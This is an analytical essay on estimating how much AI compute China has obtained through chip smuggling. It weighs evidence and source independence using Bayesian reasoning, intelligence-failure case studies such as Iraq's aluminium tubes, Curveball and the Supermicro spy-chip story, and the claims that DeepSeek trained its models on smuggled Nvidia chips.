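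The calculation may also count the same idle time twice. The 55% already allows for inference chips that are waiting for work, and the training figure allows for idle months between runs. If the 20% covers this idle time too, Corvino should have divided only the number of busy chips, which is 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. Corvino also describes the 20% as an allowance for chips that are in reserve, in transit or not yet online. That would mean roughly four-fifths of China's AI chips are out of service, which is hard to believe when Chinese companies are paying smugglers for more.

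Zakaria and Corvino compared their numbers only after finishing, so neither copied the other. Their agreement still proves little, because the top of each range is nearly three times the bottom, and a slightly different guess about utilisation would have put the two central estimates a million apart. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to even out. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than either calculation supports.

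In mid-November 2026, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* still attributed two-fifths of China's compute to remote access. Soon afterwards, ChinaTalk published a new model that lowered the estimate to one-fifth.

ChinaTalk's estimate of renting rose, even though renting's share of the total fell. Using a new model, ChinaTalk now estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough to train leading models, more than its April estimate of 1.03 million for all renting. If that is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April total. Renting became a smaller share because the estimate of everything else grew from 1.8 million to about 4.8 million. China certainly acquired chips in those months, but part of such a large increase must come from the new model, and ChinaTalk calls the numbers "illustrative, not gospel".

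The April figure for remote access was probably too high. According to ChinaTalk, sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are likely Chinese added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Subtracting this from 1.2 million leaves about 500,000 at the start of the year, half of what Zakaria estimated. The two estimates could be consistent only if Chinese companies rent a lot of compute in small clusters, which the 1.2 million figure excludes.

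New totals for China can also contain the older smuggling estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch added its smuggling estimate on 30 April to its public data on chip ownership. Anyone who builds a total from that data and then adds 660,000 for smuggling counts the same chips twice.

### Estimating from the overlap between two lists

There is a way to estimate a hidden total without borrowing a detection rate. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a tenth of the new batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is

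total = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both

In August 2024, a month after The Wall Street Journal counted about 70 sellers, The New York Times found nearly 100. Suppose 35 were on both lists (the overlap is invented, because the newspapers didn't publish full lists). The estimated number of sellers would then be 70 × 100 ÷ 35 = 200. The two newspapers would have found 135 different sellers between them, leaving about 65 undiscovered. An estimate like this would test the range of 38 to 150 that CNAS and Epoch AI used for 2024.

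The formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect a seller's chance of being on the other. If both newspapers searched the same websites, they would find many of the same sellers, and the estimate would be too low. An overlap of 50 instead of 35, for example, would reduce the estimate to 140. If one newspaper searched only in Shenzhen and the other only in Beijing, they would find almost no sellers in common, and the estimate would be far too high. The estimate also leaves out sellers who had no chance of appearing on either list, such as those who sell only to people they know.

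Epoch AI's lists show how misleading this formula can be. Its diversion list has 12 entries, and its dealer list names six sellers or brokers, five of whom are also on the diversion list. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 smuggling operations in total. Epoch AI already knows of 13, so this would mean investigators had found almost all of them. The overlap is so large only because Epoch AI built both lists from the same press reports.

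Serial numbers would work better than names. Suppose server makers listed 3,000 servers that had gone missing in Malaysia and Thailand, and Chinese loan filings listed the serial numbers of 400 smuggled servers. If 24 were on both lists, there would be about 50,000 smuggled servers in China. This assumes that the missing servers had all reached China and that borrowers were as likely to pledge them as other smuggled servers. Those assumptions may be wrong, but investigators could check them more easily than a detection rate taken from tax evasion.

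### Half of one per cent or a third

Nvidia's figure of "less than one half of one percent" and Epoch AI's figure of a third measure different things, so both could be right.

Nvidia counts only diversion in court cases and seems to divide it by its worldwide supply. Epoch AI counts all smuggling, including an estimate of what nobody has detected, and divides it by the compute physically in China. Its report also gives smuggled chips as a share of the world's compute, about 3%, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100e. The same smuggling can therefore look very small or very large:

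| What counts as smuggled | H100e | Share of world compute | Share of compute in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal cases in Epoch AI's table, dated Super Micro shipments only | 31,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| The same cases, half of the Super Micro servers | 72,000 | 0.3% | 4% |
| The same cases, all of the Super Micro servers | 143,000 | 0.7% | 8% |
| All alleged diversion | 282,000 | 1.3% | 15% |
| Epoch AI's central estimate | 660,000 | 3% | 35% |

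Nvidia's claim holds in the first two rows and fails in the third, though the comparison is approximate because the company was probably counting chips rather than H100e. Dividing by China's compute instead of the world's changes the result by a factor of about 12, and the choice of what to count changes it by up to another factor of 21.

Nvidia's denominator would suit measuring how often its chips are diverted, if the company counted all diversion and not just what prosecutors have charged. It is the wrong one for judging whether export controls work, because the controls exist to limit China's compute. The most useful comparison may be with the compute China would have had without smuggling. On Epoch AI's figures, smuggling added 660,000 H100e to about 1.2 million from lawful imports and domestic production, an increase of more than half.

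The one-third share also depends on the date and on which compute is counted. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1–40%, and about 6% of the inference compute. Zakaria's figures put smuggled chips at a quarter of the compute inside China, but 16% when the total includes remote access. Epoch AI's one-third estimate is for the end of 2025. The same 660,000 H100e would be only about a ninth of the 6 million that ChinaTalk's new model implies for November 2026, not counting anything smuggled in 2026.

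## Accounts that are consistent but cannot be checked

Every estimate of smuggled compute starts from individual accounts, some of them detailed stories that outsiders can't test. Suppose an unnamed trader tells a reporter that a Chinese laboratory bought 3,000 Blackwell chips through a shell company in Bangkok, flew them out in crates marked as medical equipment and trained its latest model on them in a converted textile mill. The story is consistent, and no public record contradicts it. Many people would find it more convincing than the bare claim that the laboratory has smuggled chips, although it can't be more probable.

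### Why detail persuades

The probability that two statements are both true can't exceed the probability of either one. If the trader's whole story is true, the laboratory has smuggled chips, but it could have smuggled them by another route even if the story is false.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) showed that people often break this rule. In their best-known test, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85% did so in one version of the test. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

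In another of their tests, students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by how likely they were. Some saw the statement that he had killed an employee, and others saw that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police. The second statement is less probable because he might have had another motive. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second.

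Some critics think people misread the question, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a teller who isn't a feminist. That may explain some of the answers, but the error also appears in bets. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About 63% preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to the same sequence without the final green, although the longer one can win only if the shorter one does.

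Experts, too, can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. In July 1982 one group of professional forecasters put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension at 0.47%. No individual forecaster contradicted himself, because each group gave only one of the estimates. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a suspension that the first had overlooked. If so, 0.14% was too low. A reader who finds a detailed smuggling story plausible should likewise consider smuggling by any route at least as probable as that story.

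Each added detail makes the whole claim less likely, so a claim with five links at 80% each is only 33% likely to be true. A claim with four links at 95% and one at 40% is also 33% likely, but it is much easier to investigate, because confirming the weak link would raise it to 81%. Confirming any one link of the first claim would raise it only to 41%.

Detail is still useful if someone can check it. Adding 22 serial numbers to an account makes it less probable than a summary without them, but it also gives the manufacturer 22 details that it could show to be false. Mentioning a textile mill without its name or address adds detail that nobody can check.

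### Five reports or one

Agreement between sources is powerful evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report of it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 for each independent report, so five reports give

1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 96%. If all five reports come from the same trader, they count as one report, so the odds rise only to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

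Readers often don't know whether several reports share a source, and even a small chance that they do greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose five newspapers look into the claim, and each would publish it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The chance that all five publish a false claim is about 0.03% (0.2⁵) if they work independently, but 20% if they all rely on one trader.

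| Chance that all five share one source | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 100% | 25% |

The probability falls so fast because unanimous reports are a sign of a shared source. Finding out where two of the five newspapers got the story is therefore usually more useful than finding a sixth that repeats it.

### Coherence and truth

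An analyst who trusts a smuggling story because its parts fit together is relying on an idea similar to the coherence theory of justification, which philosophers have long debated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that, on this theory, a belief is justified if it fits into a coherent system of beliefs.

In *Against Coherence* (2005), the Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson disputes the idea that agreement alone can make reports credible. A report that is worthless by itself has a likelihood ratio of 1, so five such independent reports leave the odds unchanged. Agreement can strengthen the evidence only if the individual reports already have some weight.

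Olsson, and before him Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), also proved a more surprising result. Even when the sources are independent and fairly reliable, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two accounts is the more probable one, other things being equal. An invented example shows the difficulty. Two accounts each make three claims, and before any reports come in, the probabilities are:

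| | All three true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| Account B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0% |

Three independent sources then each report one claim. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability that the whole account is true rises to 77% for A and 85% for B. If the ratio is only 2, the probability is 31% for A and 29% for B. Which account is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are, so nobody can rank the accounts only by how well their claims fit together.

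In defense of coherence, Tomoji Shogenji argued that a fair comparison holds the probability of each claim fixed, and that the more coherent set is then more likely to be true as a whole. He is right, but the result follows almost directly from his definition of coherence. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, more coherent sets of claims were usually more probable, which suggests that coherence is a decent rule of thumb, though not a guarantee.

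Franz Dietrich and Luca Moretti replied by showing that if claims are coherent enough, evidence for one also supports the others. For example, if an account closely connects a laboratory's servers to its training run, a serial number that places the servers in Shanghai also makes the training run more likely. An investigator can therefore use coherence to decide what to check, but still has to check it.

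Consistency is also a less reliable sign of truth when somebody may have made the account up. Weather records fit together because they describe the same weather, but a liar can make his details fit on purpose. Consistency is then stronger evidence the harder it is to fake, and a consistent story from one person is easy to fake.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

US intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The agencies had obtained some of the tubes from an intercepted shipment. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had wanted them for artillery rockets.

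Two official inquiries reconstructed the mistake: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to the president. Their findings show how well each explanation fitted the evidence:

| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If they were for rockets |
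|---|---|---|
| Iraq bought through intermediaries | Expected | Expected, because sanctions banned all military imports |
| The alloy was very strong | Expected | Expected, because at least 14 countries used it in rockets |
| The size matched rocket tubes that Iraq had declared in 1996 | A coincidence | Expected |
| Iraq demanded very precise manufacturing | Less precise than centrifuges usually need | Odd, but inexperienced engineers often ask for too much |
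| Iraq paid up to $17.50 a tube | Not unusually high | Normal, since an American maker quoted $19.27 |

Only the evidence in the third row clearly distinguishes between the two explanations, and it favours rockets. The analysts gave great weight to the first two rows, which fit both explanations. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, which helped to hide their disagreement about what Iraq wanted them for. The Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau both thought rockets were the more likely use.

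The CIA also passed up a chance to find out. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

When Iraq explained that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". Probability theory rules out this kind of reasoning, because if one result of a test would raise the probability of a claim, the opposite result must lower it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the tubes are for centrifuges, and that finding centrifuge parts would raise that probability to 80%. If the analyst gives inspectors a 40% chance of finding parts, then finding none must lower the probability to 30%, since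 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%.

The correct explanation, that the tubes were for rockets, didn't explain everything perfectly either, so an account can have gaps and still be true. Investigators found that Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy the precise ones abroad, which they attributed to bureaucracy and fear of senior officials.

The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still believed that Iraq was restarting its programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. Three of these reports came from one foreign intelligence service and rested on forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. Copies of the documents had reached the US embassy in Rome in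 October 2002, but the CIA took months to examine them.

### Curveball

The same estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Most of the evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described truck-mounted factories that made germs for weapons. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on what he said, but would not let Americans interview him. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports based on his account between January 2000 and September 2001.

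The estimate attributed its findings on mobile factories to several sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. The DIA had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 without withdrawing his report, and another recanted in 2003. If each source had a likelihood ratio of 3, four independent sources would raise a 10% probability to 90%. Curveball alone would raise it to 25%, whether he supplied one report or a hundred. The WMD Commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where repeated articles seemed to confirm each other even when they had the same source.

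Analysts checked parts of Curveball's story. American contractors found that his design for the factories would work, and satellite images confirmed some of the buildings he described. But an engineer who had worked at those sites could have described them accurately and still lied about the weapons. A CIA officer made this objection in December 2002, but the analysts who trusted Curveball prevailed.

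One part of the story could be tested. Curveball described the route that the trucks took through a site at Djerf al-Naddaf, but satellite images showed a wall across it. Analysts knew this in 2001 but speculated that the wall, which was real, might be a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. After the war, investigators also learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and had been abroad during a fatal accident in 1998 that he claimed to have witnessed. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and concluded that he had made it all up, probably to gain asylum.

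No office had taken responsibility for testing him. DIA officials thought the analysts should do it, and the analysts mostly judged whether his reports were technically plausible. The estimate called him "credible", apparently in that narrow sense, but a policymaker would naturally take it to mean that he was reliable.

The Senate committee also criticised "layering", in which analysts base one uncertain judgment on another without carrying over its uncertainty. The estimate that Iraq might have 500 tonnes of chemical weapons rested largely on a judgment that it had been moving such weapons in spring 2002, which in turn rested largely on the presence of a particular tanker truck. If each of three such steps has a 70% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 34% chance.

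### The chips on the Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted spy chips the size of a grain of rice on server circuit boards made by Supermicro. According to *Bloomberg story to fuel suspicion of China's hardware* (2018), the story covered about 30 American companies and relied on 17 anonymous sources. Fortune (2018) recounted that, according to insiders, Amazon and Apple had both found the chips in 2015.

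Readers couldn't tell how many of the seventeen sources had seen a chip and how many had heard about one from a colleague. If all seventeen relied on one internal briefing, they would provide little more evidence than a single source.

Apple and Amazon issued unusually specific denials. Amazon wrote that it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in any of its data centres. Gruber (2018), a technology blogger, quoted that statement and concluded that either the report was significantly wrong or Apple and Amazon had lied outright. Apple told two committees of Congress in writing that "Nothing was ever found", according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). An ordinary denial is almost no evidence, but a false statement to Congress could have serious consequences, so companies that had found the chips would probably have chosen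 vaguer words. The US Department of Homeland Security also said it had no reason to doubt the companies.

The day after publication, Michael Riley, one of the reporters, wrote that physical evidence existed and that it would now be hard to keep more from emerging. Outsiders could test that prediction. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Schneier (2018) found the attack plausible but didn't believe the report, partly because he thought somebody would already have published a photograph of a chip if it were true. No photograph or altered board had appeared by February 2021, when Gruber (2021) quoted Riley's prediction back at him, and none has settled the matter since.

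Suppose a reader of the 2018 article thought it had a 50% chance of being right. Perhaps 20% of companies that had found such chips would deny it so specifically, compared with 95% of companies that hadn't. Perhaps a real attack on this scale also had a 10% chance of leaving no public physical trace for years. If the denials and the lack of physical evidence are independent, together they lower the probability to about 2%. But if a government secrecy order could explain both, they aren't independent, and something between 9% and 17% is more reasonable.

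In 2021 Bloomberg published a follow-up, Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*. It described three incidents:

- In 2010 the US Defense Department found thousands of servers sending military network data to China because of code hidden in their start-up chips.
- In 2014 Intel traced a breach to a server that had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip in one manufacturer's servers.

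Tsai (2021), in a blog post also called *The Long Hack*, quotes the reporters' explanation that the 2018 article had "captured only part of a larger chain of events". But the first two incidents involve malicious software, which is much easier to plant than a chip. They make it more likely that Chinese hackers targeted Supermicro's customers, though they hardly affect the claim that Apple and Amazon found extra chips on their boards. Only the third incident involves an added chip. An FBI warning would show that the bureau believed the chip existed, which is weaker evidence than a board with the chip on it.

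Supermicro called the follow-up a "mishmash" of old allegations. Supermicro (2021) quoted the National Security Agency as saying it "cannot confirm" that one of the incidents ever happened. That reply is weak evidence either way, since a secretive agency might use the same words about a real event. DCD reported that an outside firm, Nardello & Co, had also investigated the 2018 claims and found nothing to support them, although Supermicro was paying the firm.

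The follow-up apparently persuaded Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, but some of his readers objected that there was still no physical evidence. They had the better argument about the implants. The broader claim, that China tampered with Supermicro products in some way, is much more likely than the implant claim, partly because it is much less specific.

Early reports of chip smuggling also relied on anonymous dealers, but evidence from tenders, serial numbers and guilty pleas followed within about three years.

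### A procedure for testing an account

Suppose three newspapers report that Lantern, an invented company, trained its latest model on 8,000 smuggled B300 chips at a data centre in Hunan. An analyst can start by splitting the account into separate claims and estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The analyst can also write down what the account predicts and what evidence would rule it out.

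| Link | Probability | What it predicts | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips exist | 99% | Sales records from server makers | Too few B300s made by that date |
| They are in Hunan | 50% | Cooling equipment, loan filings, serial numbers | A power supply far below 16 MW |
| Lantern runs them | 60% | Contracts, payments, job advertisements | A lease showing that another company uses the whole site |
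| It trained the model on them | 70% | Traces of Blackwell in the published weights | A model finished before the chips arrived |
| They arrived unlawfully | 97% | No export licence | A valid licence |

The product is 20%. The last link is so strong because almost any route for a Blackwell chip into China is illegal.

The analyst should next trace each link in the account back to its original source. If all three newspapers spoke to the same trader, their stories count as one report. The analyst should then ask how the trader would know. Someone who sold the servers may be a good source on whether they reached Hunan, but he probably never saw the training run.

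Before looking for the predicted traces, the analyst writes down how likely each would be to turn up if the account were true. This makes it harder to dismiss a missing trace afterwards as unimportant. The 8,000 chips would need about 16 megawatts, at the 2 kilowatts per chip used for other Blackwell claims. If the site has only 5 megawatts, it can run no more than about 2,500 of them, so the account is wrong about the number or the place.

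Suppose instead that a loan filing lists serial numbers that match the missing servers, and the analyst raises the probability of the second link to 95%. The whole account is now 38% likely, but the chance that the smuggled chips are in Hunan is 91%. Publishing both figures is best, because otherwise a newspaper could treat the filing as proof of the whole story, and a sceptic could use doubts about the training run to dismiss the claim about the chips.

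A useful final judgment also specifies what evidence would change it. Here it might read, "20%, rising to about 40% if serial numbers place the servers in Hunan, and close to zero if the site lacks power." These figures are guesses. The total would be 12% if the three middle links were each 10 points lower, and 32% if they were each 10 points higher. An analyst who can defend only "between one in ten and one in three" should report that range.

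### Dismissing a true account

Even after Iraq and the Bloomberg report, it would also be a mistake to reject every claim without proof, because a state that hides something well leaves little proof. In November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, partly because they had seen no organised programme. After the Gulf War they found a programme much larger than any intelligence service had believed. They had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, but in 1995 Iraq began to admit the true scale, which was over 30,000 litres.

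These surprises helped cause the later error. Analysts who had missed a hidden programme in 1990 were determined not to miss another, and began to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. The WMD Commission found it reasonable to suspect Iraq given Iraq's record, but blamed the analysts for letting that suspicion harden into a presumption that Iraq had to disprove.

As with Nvidia's sampling of data centres, finding no evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that the claim, if true, would have left evidence to find. A few hundred smuggled servers in a rented hall might well leave no public trace, but spy chips in the servers of 30 companies probably would. A lack of evidence does not make either claim more likely.

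In July 2025, US officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China at only 25,000. They made the same kind of mistake as the analysts of 1990, since they seem to have counted mainly what they could see.

An innocent party can also have a true account that it can't prove. Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical and biological weapons, mostly in 1991, without inspectors present. Its officials later said, correctly, that none were left, but they couldn't account for the old stocks and had lied about them before. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active weapons programmes, which should have considerably lowered the estimated probability that Iraq had any. Many US analysts instead attributed the finding to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraq's skill at hiding things.

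## DeepSeek's chips: one claim followed from 2024 to 2026

Lantern is fictional, but DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that the hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023, faces a very similar claim. The claim is now that DeepSeek trained at least one of its V4 models on smuggled Blackwell chips in its own data centre in China. This claim contains all five links, and the evidence for them came in stages over two years. The earliest evidence concerned different chips and a different model.

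### The H800s behind V3

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million GPU hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the source of the famous "$6 million" figure. The numbers are consistent with each other. At the reported 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens, the main training run of 14.8 trillion tokens would have taken 2,048 chips about 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. But DeepSeek supplied all these figures, so their agreement shows only that it did the sums correctly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) repeats the figure of 2,048 but adds no weight to it, because it also comes from DeepSeek.

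Evidence from outside DeepSeek is better. V3's weights are consistent with training on a Hopper chip, although they don't show whether it was an H800 or an H100. A House committee also obtained Nvidia records, which its chairman, John Moolenaar, cited in a letter. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), Nvidia credited DeepSeek's R1 model, which DeepSeek built on V3, to "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. This deserves more weight than a press statement because Nvidia's staff probably didn't expect Congress to read it. It supports the claim about which chip DeepSeek used, but not the claim about how many.

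The H800s were probably lawful too. Gregory Allen told Congress that, according to former officials, the US government knew by December 2022 that sales of the H800 and A800 were undermining its export controls. It didn't block those sales until October 2023, which gave Chinese companies months to stock up.

### Fifty thousand of which chip?

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk replied "Obviously". Neither man offered evidence.

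A few days later the research firm SemiAnalysis published a more careful version. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives the breakdown and suggests that Wang may simply have confused the chip generation with the chip:

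| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 |

Wang's version therefore gave DeepSeek twice as much compute as SemiAnalysis's did. It also treated all 50,000 chips as illegal, while in the breakdown only the 10,000 H100s point to a breach of US controls. Even the 24,500 figure may be too high, because Patel and colleagues describe "orders" for H20s, some of which may not have arrived.

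Patel and colleagues presented the count as a belief and referred readers to their own hardware model for details. They also estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, but they probably got that figure by multiplying the same chip count by prices, so it doesn't confirm the count. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, repeated the figure of 50,000 chips as a report he couldn't confirm. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and was arguing for stronger export controls. These statements may all go back to SemiAnalysis, so they should count as one source at most.

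The 50,000 and 2,048 figures are compatible, though many readers took the first as proof that DeepSeek had lied about the second. The 2,048 figure is the cluster for a single training run, while the 50,000 figure is everything that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had for trading, research, training and serving users. DeepSeek wrote that its V3 costs left out earlier research and experiments.

Saleem's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* reports that Nvidia called DeepSeek's work "fully" compliant with US export rules. But Nvidia was talking about the model, and it couldn't have known about every chip that its customers' customers had resold. Notebookcheck's *DeepSeek allegedly bypassed U.S. export controls on Nvidia chips* reports that in mid-2025 a senior State Department official alleged that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell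 companies in Southeast Asia. An attempt to get chips isn't evidence that DeepSeek received any.

### Six people and a route

In December 2025 the claim shifted to Blackwell chips. The Information, citing six people with knowledge of the matter, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand of them that smugglers had brought into China.

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* reports that, according to the sources, dealers had the chips shipped legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. The dealers then took the servers apart, moved the parts through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt the machines in China. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the servers had passed an inspection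 before they were dismantled. If so, the inspectors may have done their job properly and still missed the diversion, because the servers were still there when they checked.

Six sources are a lot, but they may not all have known about the same link in the supply chain. Someone who dismantled servers in Malaysia would know the route but perhaps not the buyer, and a DeepSeek engineer would know the chips but perhaps not how they got there. Each link could easily have only one or two sources, and readers can't tell how many it has. The articles that summarised the story in the following days added no new sources.

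Nvidia called smuggling of this kind far-fetched, Tom's Hardware reported. That objection applies to the route, which is the least certain part of the account because it is the most detailed. DeepSeek could have got its Blackwells another way. The objection also became much weaker three months later, when prosecutors described the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

### The official's statement

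On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells. The official said the chips were probably at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US believed DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official wouldn't say how the government got this information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to the full story in Arab News.

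The same story quotes Saif Khan, a former White House official, on Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells". Khan asserted the link that the other official had declined to address.

The official was anonymous and spoke while the administration was divided over exports to China, including whether DeepSeek should be allowed to buy H200s. An opponent of those sales had an obvious reason to publicise the allegation. It is also unclear whether the statement was independent of The Information's story, since the same people may have talked to reporters and investigators. The official did add a new detail, the region, which gives some reason to think the government had its own information.

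Satellite images can't test that detail, because 4,000 Blackwells would need only about 8 megawatts.

A follow-up story in Virginia Business repeated the official's claim and reported that DeepSeek had withheld V4 from Nvidia and AMD before its release. DeepSeek may have been hiding its hardware, but an industry analyst thought it more likely that China was trying to put American hardware at a disadvantage. Either motive would explain the decision, so it barely changes how likely the official's claim is to be true.

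### Responses and silences

Nvidia declined to comment on the February story, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department replied. The Chinese embassy in Washington criticised the "expansive use of export controls" without addressing where the chips were. The embassy would probably have said the same thing whether or not the allegation was true.

DeepSeek had reasons to stay silent whether it used smuggled chips or rented them abroad. Beijing also blocks imports of Blackwells, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, so admitting to smuggled chips could have caused trouble in both countries. If DeepSeek was renting abroad, which most people then considered legal, it could have cleared itself by naming the provider, but that would have drawn attention to a route that many in Washington wanted to close. Its silence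 is therefore only slight evidence for smuggling over renting.

DeepSeek was also less open about V4 than about V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the infrastructure and main training runs in great detail, including the learning rates, but doesn't give the chip model, cluster size or number of GPU hours for those runs. It mentions that DeepSeek tested one technique on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. The reported speed gains are mostly for running models, so the test isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends.

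### What the weights changed

In November 2026 DePue matched the rows of starting values that survive in V4's weights to Blackwell chips, the B200 or B300 for V4-Flash and the GB200 or GB300 for V4-Pro. Before this, outsiders had only anonymous sources for DeepSeek's use of Blackwells. DePue's evidence is a public file, so it is very unlikely to share an error with those sources.

V4's quality and size had never been good evidence, because DeepSeek could have trained it on the cluster it had already disclosed. The work in a training run is roughly proportional to the model's active parameters multiplied by its training tokens. Scaling up from V3 gives:

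| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Days on 2,048 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 54 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 41 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 160 |

The two V4 runs would have taken about 200 days in all, and DeepSeek had 16 months between releasing V3 and V4. V4's newer design might have needed more or less time, but not so much more as to rule out H800s.

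The fingerprint can't tell a smuggled chip from a rented one, but it still made smuggling more likely. Suppose that after the February story a reader gave these probabilities:

| Explanation | Before the analysis | After it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used no Blackwells | 30% | about 0% |
| It rented them abroad | 20% | 29% |
| It used smuggled ones in China | 50% | 71% |

The analysis rules out the first explanation but leaves the odds between the other two unchanged at 5 to 2. The starting figures are guesses, and someone who began by thinking renting was more likely than smuggling would still think so.

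Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres and didn't rely on outside providers. This is evidence against renting, though DeepSeek's arrangements may have changed since.

The Information's sources described smuggled eight-chip servers, which fits V4-Flash well, but V4-Pro's chips usually come in racks of 72, which are much harder to smuggle. Unemployment Labs estimates 1,000–1,500 chips for V4-Flash and 2,000–2,500 for V4-Pro. The combined estimate matches "several thousand", but the V4-Flash estimate alone barely does. The ranges are also very wide, at 1,000 to 10,500 chips for the two models combined, so almost any number in the press would have fitted. It is quite possible that DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on smuggled servers at home and V4-Pro on rented racks abroad, in which case both sides of the argument are partly right.

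### The prediction that DeepSeek would remove the traces

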